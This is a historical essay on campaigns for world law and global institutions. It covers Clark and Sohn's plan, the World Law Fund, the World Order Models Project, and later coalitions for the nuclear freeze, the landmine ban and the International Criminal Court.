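Even so, the United States would have lost more power than it gained. It could block any enforcement action in the Security Council by itself. Under the plan it would have had no veto and only 30 votes among several hundred, while paying about a third of the budget. It would also have had to share the Assembly with 30 representatives from communist China, whose government it did not recognise. Iceland, which had no veto or army, would have given up an equal vote in an Assembly whose resolutions rarely bound anyone.

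### A text to argue over

Clark and Sohn offered their draft for discussion and did not expect governments to adopt it as it stood. They thought that people who feared "world government" might be less afraid of a specific assembly with specific limits, and that supporters would learn what they were agreeing to. A reader who thought 30 seats were too many for the Soviet Union could propose 20. According to Baratta, they believed that all states wanted peace and would accept the proposals if these offered a practical way to achieve it.

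The book did start discussions, at least among people who already read about the subject. The novelist Rex Stout, who had campaigned for world government, had his detective Nero Wolfe read it with admiration in *Champagne for One*. Others were unmoved. The Spectator's *Peace Through Law* (1958) remarked that a conference in Geneva had just failed to agree on fisheries and territorial waters, and that "the visionaries still call for world parliaments and world courts".

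Baratta also credits the book with contributing substantially to the movement for general and complete disarmament, which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed to the United Nations in 1959. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, agreed on a joint statement that called for disarmament in stages, an international inspection body that no country could veto, and a United Nations peace force. The statement closely resembles Clark and Sohn's plan, and American officials may well have learned from the book. But Soviet diplomats had been proposing complete disarmament since 1927, so Khrushchev could have made his proposal without the book's influence.

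The McCloy-Zorin agreement was less than the complete plan Baratta calls it. It listed what a disarmament treaty should contain, but gave no quantities or dates. McCloy recorded in a letter to Zorin that they still disagreed about whether inspectors could check the weapons a country kept, much the same dispute that had divided Baruch and Gromyko. In June 1963, as Wofford and Daley recall, President Kennedy called for "a new effort to achieve world law", but the treaty his government signed that August only banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and created no institution.

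A complete legal text could show people what a disarmed world might look like, but it could not give the Soviet or American government a reason to accept one. Clark and Sohn's timetable covered the twelve years after the new Charter took effect. Five sixths of the world's countries, including all four of the largest, first had to ratify it, and the draft did not explain who would persuade them or how. Wanting peace is also not enough to make a government accept a particular plan for it, since every government that rejected the Baruch plan or the Gromyko plan said that it wanted peace.

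The detail also made the plan harder for politicians to support. The hundred or so members of Congress who sponsored the world federation resolution of 1949 had not needed to say how many votes each country would have. A senator who supported Clark and Sohn's draft would have had to defend 30 votes for the United States to people who wanted it to keep its veto. Clark and Sohn's approach was more honest, but it was unlikely to win large majorities quickly.

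### The World Law Fund

The organisation that took the plan into schools and universities began as the Association for Education in World Government, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *Institute for World Order Records*. The association was a non-profit incorporated in Washington in November 1948 to study ways of achieving world government "through the United Nations or otherwise". In 1952 it replaced "World Government" in its name with "International Government", and in 1954 it became the Institute for International Order. Caution was probably one motive for the 1952 change, since a Senate committee approved a ban that year on funds for organisations that promoted world government.

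In July 1961 the institute sponsored a new Fund for Education Concerning World Peace Through World Law, which Clark had inspired. Two years later the fund shortened its name to the World Law Fund. It had its own managing committee and raised most of its own money. Harry Hollins, who chaired the committee until 1972, had travelled to Britain for Clark in 1958 to promote the book, according to Rutgers University Libraries. Saul Mendlovitz, a law professor at Rutgers, was the leading scholar in the fund's work and edited its first book of readings in 1962.

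That year the fund commissioned a study of American colleges and universities, which found virtually no courses on the problems of world peace. Hollins and his colleagues thought they could fill this gap. Professors who wanted to teach the subject had no textbook, and deans had no model for such a course, so the fund's University Program concentrated on producing teaching materials.

The fund began a School Program in 1963, starting with seminars it ran jointly with the Harvard Graduate School of Education. In December it hired a full-time director, Betty Reardon, a former schoolteacher. The programme wrote materials for junior and senior high schools, ran seminars to introduce teachers to the subject, and published a newsletter called *Ways and Means*. Reardon also spoke at teachers' workshops and professional meetings. Like the League of Nations Union and the atomic scientists, the fund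 worked through existing organisations, but teachers saw the same students for a whole year and could set them homework.

The fund tried to reach people outside the classroom through the arts. In 1964 the animators Faith and John Hubley released *The Hat*, a film made with the fund's support. Two sentries, voiced by the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie and the comedian Dudley Moore, patrol opposite sides of a border. One man's hat falls on the wrong side, and they argue about whether he may fetch it and why the line is there. World Policy, the fund's eventual successor, also describes seminars on world law for artists. Leonard Bernstein, the poet Robert Lowell and the painter Ben Shahn took part in 1965, and Mark Rothko and the poet Stanley Kunitz co-sponsored another in April 1966. Hollins could attract famous people to the seminars, but it is hard to find evidence that their art built support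 for institutions such as an Equity Tribunal.

### Four volumes for the classroom

The fund's largest publication was *The Strategy of World Order* (1966), a set of readings that Mendlovitz edited with Richard Falk, an international lawyer at Princeton. Its four volumes ran to almost 2,300 pages and covered war prevention, international law, the United Nations, and disarmament and economic development. The paperbacks cost $2.50 or $3.50 each, or $10 for the set. Lehman (1958), in *World Peace Through World Law*, lists Clark and Sohn's single volume at $7.50, so the fund had made the subject much cheaper to teach.

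Each chapter collected writings by political scientists, lawyers, economists and others, with questions for students about how the writings compared. The last reading in each chapter was a passage from Clark and Sohn, which students could use as a standard for judging the rest. After reading about the Security Council, for example, a class could discuss what would change if the Executive Council replaced it. Mendlovitz called Clark and Sohn's plan a "relevant utopia", meaning a design far from the present world but detailed enough to compare with it. He thought it would be useful even if it proved impractical, because then "the student must construct his own relevant utopia".

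Rosalyn Higgins, a British international lawyer who later became president of the International Court of Justice, reviewed the set for the Michigan Law Review in *Falk & Mendlovitz* (1967). She called it an excellent set of teaching books, but she doubted the plan itself and thought the editors had not answered doubters like her. The editors said that students could build a bridge from the existing world to Clark and Sohn's design "or in some other way". Higgins replied that the volumes never examined whether the plan was a feasible bridge or dealt with the political and psychological obstacles to its acceptance, and that no other way clearly emerged.

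Mendlovitz's defence was fair for a teacher, since students can learn a lot about the veto by imagining its absence. It was weaker for an organisation that wanted the institutions to exist. The editors also left out most "realist" writers, who think that power matters more than law between states. Higgins had no doubt that this was right, but students would meet realist arguments as soon as they tried to persuade a senator or a general.

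She also found the treatment of economic development inadequate, since it received about 150 pages and disarmament nearly 500. The fund had already learned something about priorities outside the United States at a conference it held in New Delhi in 1964. In 1967 it began the World Order Models Project, in which scholars from several regions designed their own systems.

### Did the students become a constituency?

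The fund described itself as a world education programme on the inadequacies of the international system and the need for "world authority structures". According to World Policy's history, the fund hoped future generations would look for solutions from a global rather than a national perspective. Its staff would train teachers, who would teach students, some of whom would later become voters, lawyers and officials who regarded world institutions as normal. Because each teacher reaches new students every year, a small staff could in principle influence a great many people.

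The first steps partly worked, and world order became a subject people could study at American universities. The fund and its successor helped to establish several centres for it, seven of which received grants, and by the late 1970s the successor was publishing a guide to courses. The School Program lasted 14 years. Reardon later founded an international institute for training peace educators, so the programme contributed to a profession that still exists.

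The number of students it reached is unknown, because the School Program's office files are missing from the surviving records and a list of courses does not show how many people took them or what they did afterwards. It is also hard to credit the fund with the growth of teaching, because the Vietnam War gave professors and students an urgent reason to study war after 1965, whether or not they had received a reader.

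The war also showed how students could organise around an issue. In March 1965 teachers and students at the University of Michigan held an all-night "teach-in" on Vietnam, and the idea spread quickly to other campuses. The next month about 20,000 people marched in Washington against the war. Many of the young men among them could expect to be drafted. A student who had read Clark and Sohn might agree with every page, but nothing would happen to him that year if the Charter stayed as it was. The fund had made the design better known but had done little to make it matter more to people.

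The World Law Fund also gave students no organisation to join. United World Federalists had local chapters that could lobby their congressmen, while the Fund had only donors, readers and people who attended seminars. Without members, it was protected from the collapse in membership that had ruined the federalists, but students it convinced had no particular way to act on their views after the course.

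The fund's leaders seem to have recognised that teaching in schools was not enough. In 1971 the parent institute began a two-year publicity campaign on United Nations peacekeeping, with public service announcements and workshops in selected cities. In 1974, by then called the Institute for World Order, it held seminars for leaders in business, law, labour and religion, and sent field workers to local citizens' groups to connect "people's local concerns and needs to global problems". Rutgers University Libraries, whose archivist went through the records of these public education projects, conclude that they show "the difficulty of broadening active constituencies" for peace. The institute started a larger, planned five-year project in 1976 but ended it after one year, partly for lack of money.

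## The World Order Models Project, 1966 to the 1990s

The World Law Fund built its teaching around Clark and Sohn's plan, which needed support far beyond the United States. In 1964 the fund held its first conference abroad, in New Delhi. According to World Policy, the fund presented what it considered the world's greatest problems to an Indian audience and intended to bring in other regions later.

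Scholars from poorer countries had different priorities. Falk, who edited the fund's classroom readings with Saul Mendlovitz, recalled in a 2015 interview that colleagues from the North mostly feared war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Colleagues from the South wanted to develop their economies, overcome the effects of colonial rule and stay out of the Cold War. An Indian economist concerned mainly with poverty had little reason to spend years promoting a Charter meant mainly to disarm the two superpowers.

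Mendlovitz and Harry Hollins, the fund's chairman, decided to let scholars in several regions design the world they wanted and explain how to reach it, and called this the World Order Models Project. The change made political sense, since people in Delhi or Santiago might be more willing to argue at home for a proposal that had been written there. Clark and Sohn's plan became one option among several. In November 1969 Mendlovitz asked the research directors whether they would recommend the plan's development authority and, if not, why not.

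### The first meetings

Sources disagree about when the project began. UIA's *World Order Models Project (WOMP)*, an entry in a directory of international organisations, gives 1966 as the founding year, while Rutgers University Libraries give 1967. Kent (1972), in *Plan for Designing the Future*, reviews the project from outside, using the memoranda that Mendlovitz sent to the teams, the first on 19 October 1967. The two founding years are compatible if the fund planned the project in 1966 and recruited the teams in 1967.

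World Policy's timeline lists the teams' first meeting in New Delhi under both 1967 and 1968. The later year is more likely, because Kent reports that the directors had met about twice a year since 1968, and the timeline's 1967 entry also includes three task forces that the project set up only in its second phase, in the 1970s. The 1964 New Delhi conference was a separate event, held before the teams existed.

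Kent lists eight teams. Seven covered Africa, Europe, India, Japan, Latin America, North America and the Soviet Union, and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung led the eighth, which was "transnational". China had no team, though Paul Lin of McGill University in Montreal spoke for it at a later seminar. The Soviet team had three directors, but its work is hard to find in the results. Lasswell (1977), in *The Promise of the World Order Modelling Movement*, cites eight essays from the project's 1975 summary volume, and none is by a Soviet scholar. The project could bring Indian and African scholars into the discussion more easily than it could reach the Soviet government, which had refused the Baruch plan.

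### Values first, then a design

The teams could disagree about institutions, but they had to work from a short list of shared values. These were originally the prevention of war, economic well-being and social justice. Mendlovitz had added ecological balance by 1970, and World Policy's list also includes political participation. Mendlovitz gave each value a minimum and a maximum. For example, a team could aim to make wars rarer or to prevent them altogether.

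Kent quotes a 1970 description of the method, which had five steps:

1. Examine the present international system and its most important trends.
2. Extend those trends to the 1990s.
3. Describe alternative systems and test them on paper.
4. Choose the one that best realises the values.
5. Explain the steps that would lead to it from the present system.

A team concerned about hunger might begin with harvests and grain prices, estimate how many people would go short in 1990, and compare a world food authority with regional grain reserves. If it chose the food authority, it would have to explain in the fifth step why countries with surplus grain would agree to one. That explanation would have to include a constituency for the authority.

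In March 1970 Mendlovitz defined the project's main terms. A utopia was any social system qualitatively different from the present one. A "relevant utopia", the term he had applied to Clark and Sohn's plan, had to describe the new system and the transition to it in enough concrete detail for an intelligent reader to judge how feasible the system was. He stressed that "relevant" did not mean politically feasible. A "preferred world" was what a scholar recommended after working through at least one relevant utopia.

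Some of the directors wanted to specify the future institutions in detail, while others wanted to agree on goals and let people learn along the way which institutions would serve those goals. Mendlovitz preferred to specify, because he thought vague descriptions of the future had produced vague advice about how to get there. But he conceded that both approaches might recommend the same steps for the next five years.

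He also told the teams not to wait until they had finished projecting trends. In September 1969 he wrote that they needed to "wrench [themselves] from history and work backwards" from the world they preferred. Working backwards can identify the steps needed before a world assembly could meet, such as a treaty and a conference to draft it, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will call the conference.

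The project had little contact with people in power. In March 1968 Mendlovitz asked each team to interview six to twelve members of its country's elite, which would have meant 48 to 96 people worldwide. The interviewers were to ask what these people expected and wanted by 1990, and nothing in Mendlovitz's instructions suggests that the interviewers were also meant to recruit them. Kent thought the interviews premature because the teams had plenty of ideas but no proposals yet for anyone to react to.

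Kent also complained that the agenda only grew. In a memorandum of February 1970, Mendlovitz listed human rights, the seabed, outer space, computers, energy and the environment among the subjects the teams had neglected. Kent thought that having so many topics tempted the teams to analyse problems without proposing solutions.

In June 1970 Mendlovitz suggested that the designs might themselves help bring about the new world. In his view, if responsible intellectuals on several continents took the task seriously and presented a vivid picture of a better system, they would already have begun the transition. This was the project's most direct explanation of how its work would build support. A vivid proposal can attract people, as Emery Reves's book did in 1945, but Reves's readers had just heard about Hiroshima and could soon join an organisation that lobbied Congress.

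### What the teams could not settle

The first phase ended in about 1973 with a seminar at Northfield, Massachusetts. *Is the World Going and Who Is Getting It There?*, a participant's account, describes a division between rich and poor countries that had largely replaced the one between capitalism and socialism. North Americans had shifted their attention from atomic war to pollution and the limits to economic growth. Scholars from poorer countries were less worried about either danger. They said that conventional weapons could kill their people just as well, and that poverty was a worse pollutant than growth.

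The Latin American team cared most about participation. Its members argued that small countries were sovereign only in name if others made the decisions that affected them, and they wanted the region to integrate its economies and foreign policies so that it could bargain as an equal. An Indian speaker was more pessimistic. He called his country "a passive target of history" and said that it might need guns to gain autonomy. When an American participant objected that this was the wrong position, the speaker replied that it was nevertheless his position. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974.

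The participants did agree that the remedy for poverty would have to come from politics more than from science. But according to the account, there was "not even a road" to world government, and "unbridgeable chasms" divided even a small, friendly group of independent thinkers, which raised the question of what to expect from the world at large. Everyone at Northfield could accept the values on the list, which were peace, well-being, justice and a healthy environment, as goals, but they ranked them differently, and a treaty has to settle which goal gives way when two conflict.

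### Falk's central guidance system

The most detailed design was Richard Falk's *A Study of Future Worlds* (1975). Falk wanted a world that, by the end of the century, had stopped population growth, was dismantling its armed forces, and guaranteed everyone food, housing, education, health care and work. It would also protect other species and have a global system to oversee the side effects of new technology.

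*The Disorder of World Thought*, Kelley and Wekkin's hostile but detailed review of the project's literature, describes the institutions Falk proposed. A World Polity Association would provide what he called central guidance. It would have a world assembly, an executive council, a cabinet and agencies for particular tasks. Clark and Sohn's Charter required governments to hand over their authority in one step, but Falk expected the association to grow out of regional organisations, specialised agencies, the United Nations and groups that worked across borders. These would become steadily stronger between the 1970s and 2000, while the capabilities of nation-states would stagnate and fall by half.

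Falk's plan therefore owed as much to Mitrany as to the federalists. Mitrany had relied on each agency's usefulness to win it supporters, but Falk also wanted a political movement. He expected the transition to pass through stages of awareness, mobilisation and transformation.

In the awareness stage, people would learn that their problems were connected and that their governments could not solve them alone. Teachers would do much of this work through courses on world order. Research groups such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Club of Rome, which had published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, would supply the evidence. Falk even hoped for some help from multinational companies, because they had an interest in open borders.

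Mobilisation would turn this awareness into pressure. Falk looked for allies among governments he considered progressive, such as those of Sweden, Norway and Canada, and among cities such as New York. He also looked to movements for labour, women's rights and minority rights, whose values he thought were close to the project's. These movements could spread those values by joining Amnesty International's petition campaigns for political prisoners, or by pressing investors to withdraw money from repressive countries.

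In the transformation stage, international bodies would acquire real powers. Falk suggested starting with matters that already crossed borders, such as aircraft hijacking, satellite broadcasting, the drug trade and ownership in space. The United Nations might regulate these independently, and governments that became used to cooperating on them might then cooperate on other matters.

Falk went well beyond Clark and Sohn's draft by naming governments, movements and first tasks. He was also right that petitions and divestment could attract many people who had never read a book on world order.

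It is hard to get from those campaigns to a World Polity Association. People join Amnesty because they want a government to release prisoners, and they can work for that all their lives without wanting a world assembly. Falk's friendly governments were also the wrong ones to start with if the aim was disarmament. In Putnam's terms, Washington and Moscow had the narrow win-sets, and a larger movement in Stockholm could not widen them.

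### Who was supposed to act

Three of Falk's colleagues disagreed with him about where support would come from, and even about whether the world needed strong central institutions. They were Rajni Kothari, who directed a research centre in Delhi; Ali Mazrui, a political scientist from Kenya; and Galtung. The table compares their designs with Falk's.

| | Preferred world | Central institutions | Who would bring it about |
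|---|---|---|---|
| Falk | Central guidance system that grows out of existing bodies | World assembly, council, cabinet and agencies | Educators, social movements, progressive governments and cities |
| Kothari | Federation of 20 to 25 large powers, balanced by regional and Third World associations | No strong federal authority | National elites of Third World countries |
| Mazrui | Federation of cultures that treat one another as equals | Loosely defined, with a federal role in developing a shared culture | People who can spread a shared culture, by implication |
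| Galtung | About 1,500 small societies | A limited authority for essentials such as food and ecological balance | A citizens' movement and dissident officials |

Kothari had little faith in education, which he considered expensive and culturally disruptive, or in movements of workers and young people. In *Footsteps into the Future* (1974), he wanted the leaders of poorer countries to pool their resources, coordinate their diplomacy and recruit sympathetic international civil servants. These leaders already controlled governments, so he did not have to build a constituency from nothing. But they would be bargaining for a larger share of power for their own states and had no obvious reason to give any of it to a world body.

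Kothari's strategy was partly tested in May 1974, when developing countries used their majority in the United Nations General Assembly to declare a "New International Economic Order", calling for fairer terms of trade and more control over foreign companies. The rich countries never put most of it into effect. The coalition could win votes in the Assembly, but apart from the oil exporters, its members had little the rich countries feared losing.

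Mazrui thought people needed to share more of a culture before they would share institutions. In *A World Federation of Cultures* (1976), he wanted every culture to enjoy equal esteem, so that the shared culture would not simply be Western. This resembles Niebuhr's view that community has to come before government, except that Mazrui hoped to create the community deliberately. His approach implies a very long campaign in schools, books and broadcasting, with no treaty for supporters to demand in the meantime.

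Galtung wanted to break up the largest states because he thought small societies were more democratic and could not dominate others. When he published *The True Worlds* in 1980, the world had about 4.4 billion people, so 1,500 societies would have averaged about 3 million people each. The United States would have become about 75 countries. He nevertheless accepted that some central authority would have to see to the world's food, employment and ecological balance.

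Change would begin with local citizens' groups and reach governments as members of those groups took government jobs. Galtung's model was Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Galtung imagined a million people like him in foreign offices, defence ministries and company headquarters. Such people could expose a policy or refuse to carry it out. It is less clear how they would jointly found and run a food authority. A government that screens its officials could also keep most of them out.

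A campaign could not have worked for all four designs at once. Falk's supporters would ask governments to strengthen the United Nations, Kothari's would first want Third World countries to bargain together, and Galtung's would want the largest states to dissolve. The project gave readers on several continents a choice of designs, but that choice divided an already small number of supporters.

### The institute's campaigns at home

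In 1972 the World Law Fund merged with its parent, which took the name Institute for World Order that December. The project became one of the institute's programmes, and Mendlovitz was its president from 1974 to 1977. He and his colleagues also tried to win support in the United States more directly.

The institute held its first seminar for leaders in June 1974, with the Kettering Foundation. The people it invited had influence that students lacked, but the institute asked them to adopt a general outlook and had no bill or treaty for them to support.

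The Community Action Program, which sent field workers to local citizens' groups that year, was the institute's best attempt to deal with salience. A person who does not care about trade rules may care a great deal about the price of bread, and an organiser can explain the connection. The programme soon became known as Reassessing of American Values. In September 1974 the institute's board let it become a separate organisation, so within a year the institute had lost the staff who were trying to build it a local following.

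The short-lived public education project of 1976 dealt with disarmament, human rights, food and the new economic order, and held ten seminars in its last six months. In the autumn of 1976 the institute also took in the Food Action Center, a Washington group that organised young people to work on hunger. The centre raised its own money, moved to another sponsor in October 1978 and closed two months later. According to Rutgers University Libraries, a grants committee also gave over $2 million for peace education and research between 1964 and 1978, or roughly $140,000 a year.

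The arms race gave the institute a clearer subject. It prepared for the United Nations General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, held in 1978, with a campaign called Operation Turning Point. Staff produced pamphlets and slide shows for a national media campaign, and a field representative told local coalitions how to use them. The campaign distributed $100,000 in grants, giving priority to groups outside the traditional peace movement. It also paid $50,000 towards a position paper by Robert Johansen, the institute's new president, on the political steps needed to abolish war.

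Operation Turning Point had a scheduled event to organize around and a subject that many Americans feared. But the special session could only make recommendations, so American supporters had no vote in Congress to influence. Within a few years, a much larger movement had grown around the nuclear freeze, a proposal simple enough to put on a local ballot.

In 1975 the project's scholars launched a journal, *Alternatives*, where they could disagree in public without having to produce a joint plan. The institute moved closer to American policy debates. It became the World Policy Institute in 1982, according to Kook Science's *Institute for World Order*, and started *World Policy Journal* the following year. World Policy says the journal's writers contributed to reports on the American economy for a commission under Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York. These writers had more influence on American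 politicians than the project's scholars had, but they were no longer trying to persuade politicians to found a world authority.

### Critics and participants

The project's second phase began in the mid-1970s with more scholars and the more ambitious aim of agreeing on a single model. Kothari joined Mendlovitz as director in about 1977, and institutions in Tokyo, Delhi and Argentina became joint sponsors. Falk recalls that the first phase had worked because the members agreed to disagree. The second phase ended in frustration, however. Mendlovitz still wanted a strong global constitution, but most of the others either had no interest in promoting one or suspected it was a disguised Western plan for domination.

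Kelley and Wekkin thought the whole approach mistaken. In their view, the project's scholars, like the idealists of the 1920s, believed that people would accept a new system once someone explained it rationally. They argued that politics is a contest between interests and that any new distribution of wealth and power will have opponents. They doubted that hungry people would put endangered species ahead of their own needs, or that Americans protesting taxes at home would send money to strangers abroad.

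The project's scholars had replies to some of this criticism. Falk saw the same fault in designers such as Clark and Sohn, whom he accused of "premature specificity". In 2015 he said that they expected change to come from the best ideas and from winning arguments after dinner, whereas he thought it came from social forces. Kothari's strategy was also about power, since he wanted poor countries to combine against rich ones. The charge of naivety applies much more to the project's hopes for education than to Kothari.

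Falk's answer is still incomplete. Labour and women's movements are social forces, but he did not explain why they would use their strength to win a world assembly when they had more urgent demands. By 2015 he had become more doubtful. He warned that a world government without a world community would probably collapse or become a tyranny, and he saw almost no desire for world government among elites or the public.

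Critics also objected to the project's methods. Kelley and Wekkin complained that nobody could test a "model" of something that did not exist. Mendlovitz admitted in 1975 that the teams had found more problems of method than they could solve. Galtung replied that extending present trends only predicted catastrophe, so scholars had to study what might be possible as well as what existed. This is a good reason to design alternatives, but a transition strategy includes testable claims about existing people and organisations. Scholars could have asked union members whether they would support a world assembly, or counted how many graduates of a world order course later did anything about the subject.

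Falk thought a dialogue between regions about values worked best when scholars shared some norms and felt no compulsion to overcome their remaining differences. This is sensible advice for a research network, because a journal can print four designs side by side, but governments that found an institution have to ratify the same design.

### McKeil's case for a second project

McKeil (2022), in *Revisiting the world order models project*, argues for reviving the project with better methods. He accepts that the original had serious methodological limits and does not think the project can replace conventional research on international order. But he believes a modified version, "World Order Models Project 2.0", could supplement that research and offer governments policy options that do not centre on the great powers. He sees growing demand for such options in Europe and especially in the Global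 South.

A government that wants such options is a better audience than the original teams had, because it can put a proposal on a diplomatic agenda. It still has to find support at home and among other governments. In his later book, *Cosmopolitan Imaginaries and International Disorder* (2025), McKeil explains why this is hard. Plans for a united world imply that some authority will rank above others, which raises the question of who gave it that right, and groups that do not see themselves as part of the supposed world community organise against it. He finds that such opposition from nationalists and states has repeatedly overwhelmed these plans, above all during economic and international crises.

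His explanation fits the second phase of the original project well. Even scholars who shared Mendlovitz's values suspected that his constitution would serve the West. People outside the project, who had never met him and might not have shared his values, would probably have been harder to convince.

### What remained by the 1990s

In 1991 the New School for Social Research in New York absorbed the World Policy Institute, and the World Order Models Project and *Alternatives* separated from the institute. A scholar who discovered the project as a graduate student in the mid-1990s wrote in *Critical Muslim* that it was already moribund by then. The project's last official volume had come out early in the decade.

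The essay still praises the project for asking scholars from Asia, Africa and Latin America what kind of world they wanted, at a time when the study of international relations was almost entirely Anglo-American. This was an achievement, and *Alternatives* gave the same kind of scholarship a lasting outlet. But the essay reports that decades of similar efforts by others have hardly changed the discipline's European foundations. The project did more to create a network of scholars than to change what most students of the subject learned.

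The project's reach into government is harder to trace. *The Rationale of the World Order Models Project* (1972) began as a paper for a conference of the United Nations Institute for Training and Research, so people in and around the UN had at least heard of the project. No government adopted any of its designs, and none of the central institutions it proposed were created.

The teams had designed their preferred worlds for the 1990s, and that decade did produce a new global institution with considerable power. The World Trade Organization opened in 1995 and could authorise trade sanctions against members that broke its rules. Exporters and other businesses in many countries wanted those rules and could lobby their own governments for them. Falk remembers that the project's second phase paid little attention to economic globalisation.

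## Coalitions for single treaties, 1980 to 2026

The World Order Models Project had tried to redesign the whole international system. From about 1980, campaigners had more success by asking for one rule or one body at a time.

People could support a narrow demand without agreeing on how to govern the world. In 1996, for example, doctors and pacifists calling for a ban on landmines were joined by fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. A narrow demand also let voters check whether a government had done what they asked. But a treaty on one weapon leaves the rest of the system unchanged, and it may create a rule without an institution to enforce it.

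| Campaign | Demand | Coalition | Friendly governments | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, from 1980 | American and Soviet halt to testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | American local groups, churches and town councils | None with a decisive role, but allies in Congress | Local ballots and Congress | No freeze, but talks on reductions from 1982 |
| Landmine ban, 1992 to 1997 | Complete ban on antipersonnel mines | Over 1,000 groups in about 60 countries | Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium, South Africa | Separate talks with majority voting | Treaty with 162 members in 2026 |
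| International Criminal Court, 1995 to 1998 | Permanent court to try individuals | About 800 groups | About 60 "like-minded" states | UN conference in Rome | Court with 125 members at the start of 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2007 to 2017 | Complete ban on nuclear weapons | Over 400 groups | Austria, Mexico, Ireland, South Africa, Brazil | UN conference with majority voting | Treaty with 75 members in 2026, none with nuclear weapons |

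### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft built mainly to carry them. Each side would be able to verify that the other had stopped. People could understand the idea without knowing one missile from another and support it without trusting the Soviet government.

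Organisers began with local ballots. In November 1980 voters in western Massachusetts approved the nuclear freeze in 59 of 62 towns, including most of those that chose Ronald Reagan for president the same day. In autumn 1982 it passed in nine of the ten states that voted on it, failing only in Arizona. On 12 June that year, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, up to a million people filled Central Park in New York and the streets around it.

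Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. It passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but voted money for the new MX missile later that month. The Senate set the freeze aside in October. The resolution had no legal force, so members could vote for it to please one group of voters and for the missile to please another.

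Polls in these years usually found that at least 70 percent of Americans favoured a nuclear freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, supported it and lost 49 states. Reagan won 59 percent of the vote, so if voters resembled those polled, at least 29 percent of them, or about half of Reagan's supporters, favoured the freeze and voted for him anyway.

The freeze movement seems to have affected arms talks. In May 1982, when it was near its peak, Reagan proposed negotiations on reducing long-range nuclear weapons, and they opened at the end of June. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the protests led the administration to start talks sooner than it wanted. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983, later recalled that officials had seen the movement as a threat to congressional support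 for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election.

The movement had much less influence over what the negotiators offered. Reagan's opening proposal would have required the Soviet Union to give up far more of its land-based missiles than the United States, and the Soviet delegates walked out in late 1983 after American missiles arrived in Europe. The 1987 treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow. American protesters could make refusing to negotiate politically damaging for Reagan, but most of them could not judge whether his offers were serious. Baruch's audience in 1946 had the same difficulty.

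### Landmines

The campaign against landmines looked for governments willing to act first, whereas the freeze campaign had tried to change a superpower's policy through its voters. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They demanded a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which go off when a person steps on or near them and may still do so decades after a war. They rejected exceptions for "smart" mines that switch themselves off, because each army would have claimed that its mines qualified.

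The obvious forum for banning anti-personnel mines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and in 1996 they agreed only on new restrictions. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria drafted a text. Delegates at the final talks in Oslo could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. They refused a United States request for an exception for Korea, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997.

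Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty because they fear Russia. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Poland's took effect on 20 February 2026. The treaty now has 162 members, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined in 2025, and Lebanon, which joined in 2026. The 35 countries outside it include China, India, Russia and the United States, which together have about two fifths of the world's people.

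Ukraine is still a member but claims to have suspended the treaty until its war with Russia ends. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. A member at war also cannot complete a withdrawal.

The treaty did not create an inspectorate. Members report on their own compliance, and the campaign's research arm, Landmine Monitor, checks their conduct and publishes its findings every year. A coalition that stays together after winning its treaty can do some of the work of an institution, but it cannot enter military depots or punish violations.

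### A court for individuals

The International Criminal Court is the clearest example of a modern coalition helping to create a new global institution. It has judges, a prosecutor and the power to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. World federalists had argued since the 1940s that international law should apply to individuals. In 1995 a small group of organisations founded the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, and William Pace, who ran the World Federalist Movement, became its convenor.

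Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of an international criminal court at the United Nations in 1989, hoping it could try drug traffickers, and government lawyers produced a draft in 1994. The wars in Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda made the need for a court easier to explain. The Security Council set up a temporary tribunal for each, which gave diplomats working examples to copy.

The coalition had grown to about 800 groups by the time governments met in Rome in June 1998. More than 200 of the groups sent people. The coalition divided its members into teams that each followed one part of the draft treaty, and it published counts of how many governments supported each option. Small delegations, which could not attend every meeting, relied on its reports. About 60 governments, including Canada, Germany and Argentina, had already agreed on the main points and formed a like-minded group.

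The hardest dispute was over who could start a case. The United States wanted the power to block prosecutions of its citizens, preferably through the Security Council. The like-minded governments and the coalition wanted an independent prosecutor, and they mostly got one. The court can try a crime if it happened on a member's territory or the accused is a member's citizen, so an American soldier could face charges for something done in a member state. The Security Council can refer other cases and suspend a case for a year at a time.

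On 17 July 1998, 120 countries voted for the statute of the International Criminal Court, seven voted against it and 21 abstained. The United States, China and Israel were among the seven. The court opened in July 2002, after 60 countries had ratified the statute.

At the beginning of 2026 the International Criminal Court had 125 members, including Hungary, which had given notice in June 2025 that it would leave a year later. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departure in September 2025. Burundi had left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, but the court keeps its authority over crimes committed before a country leaves. In March 2025 the Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague.

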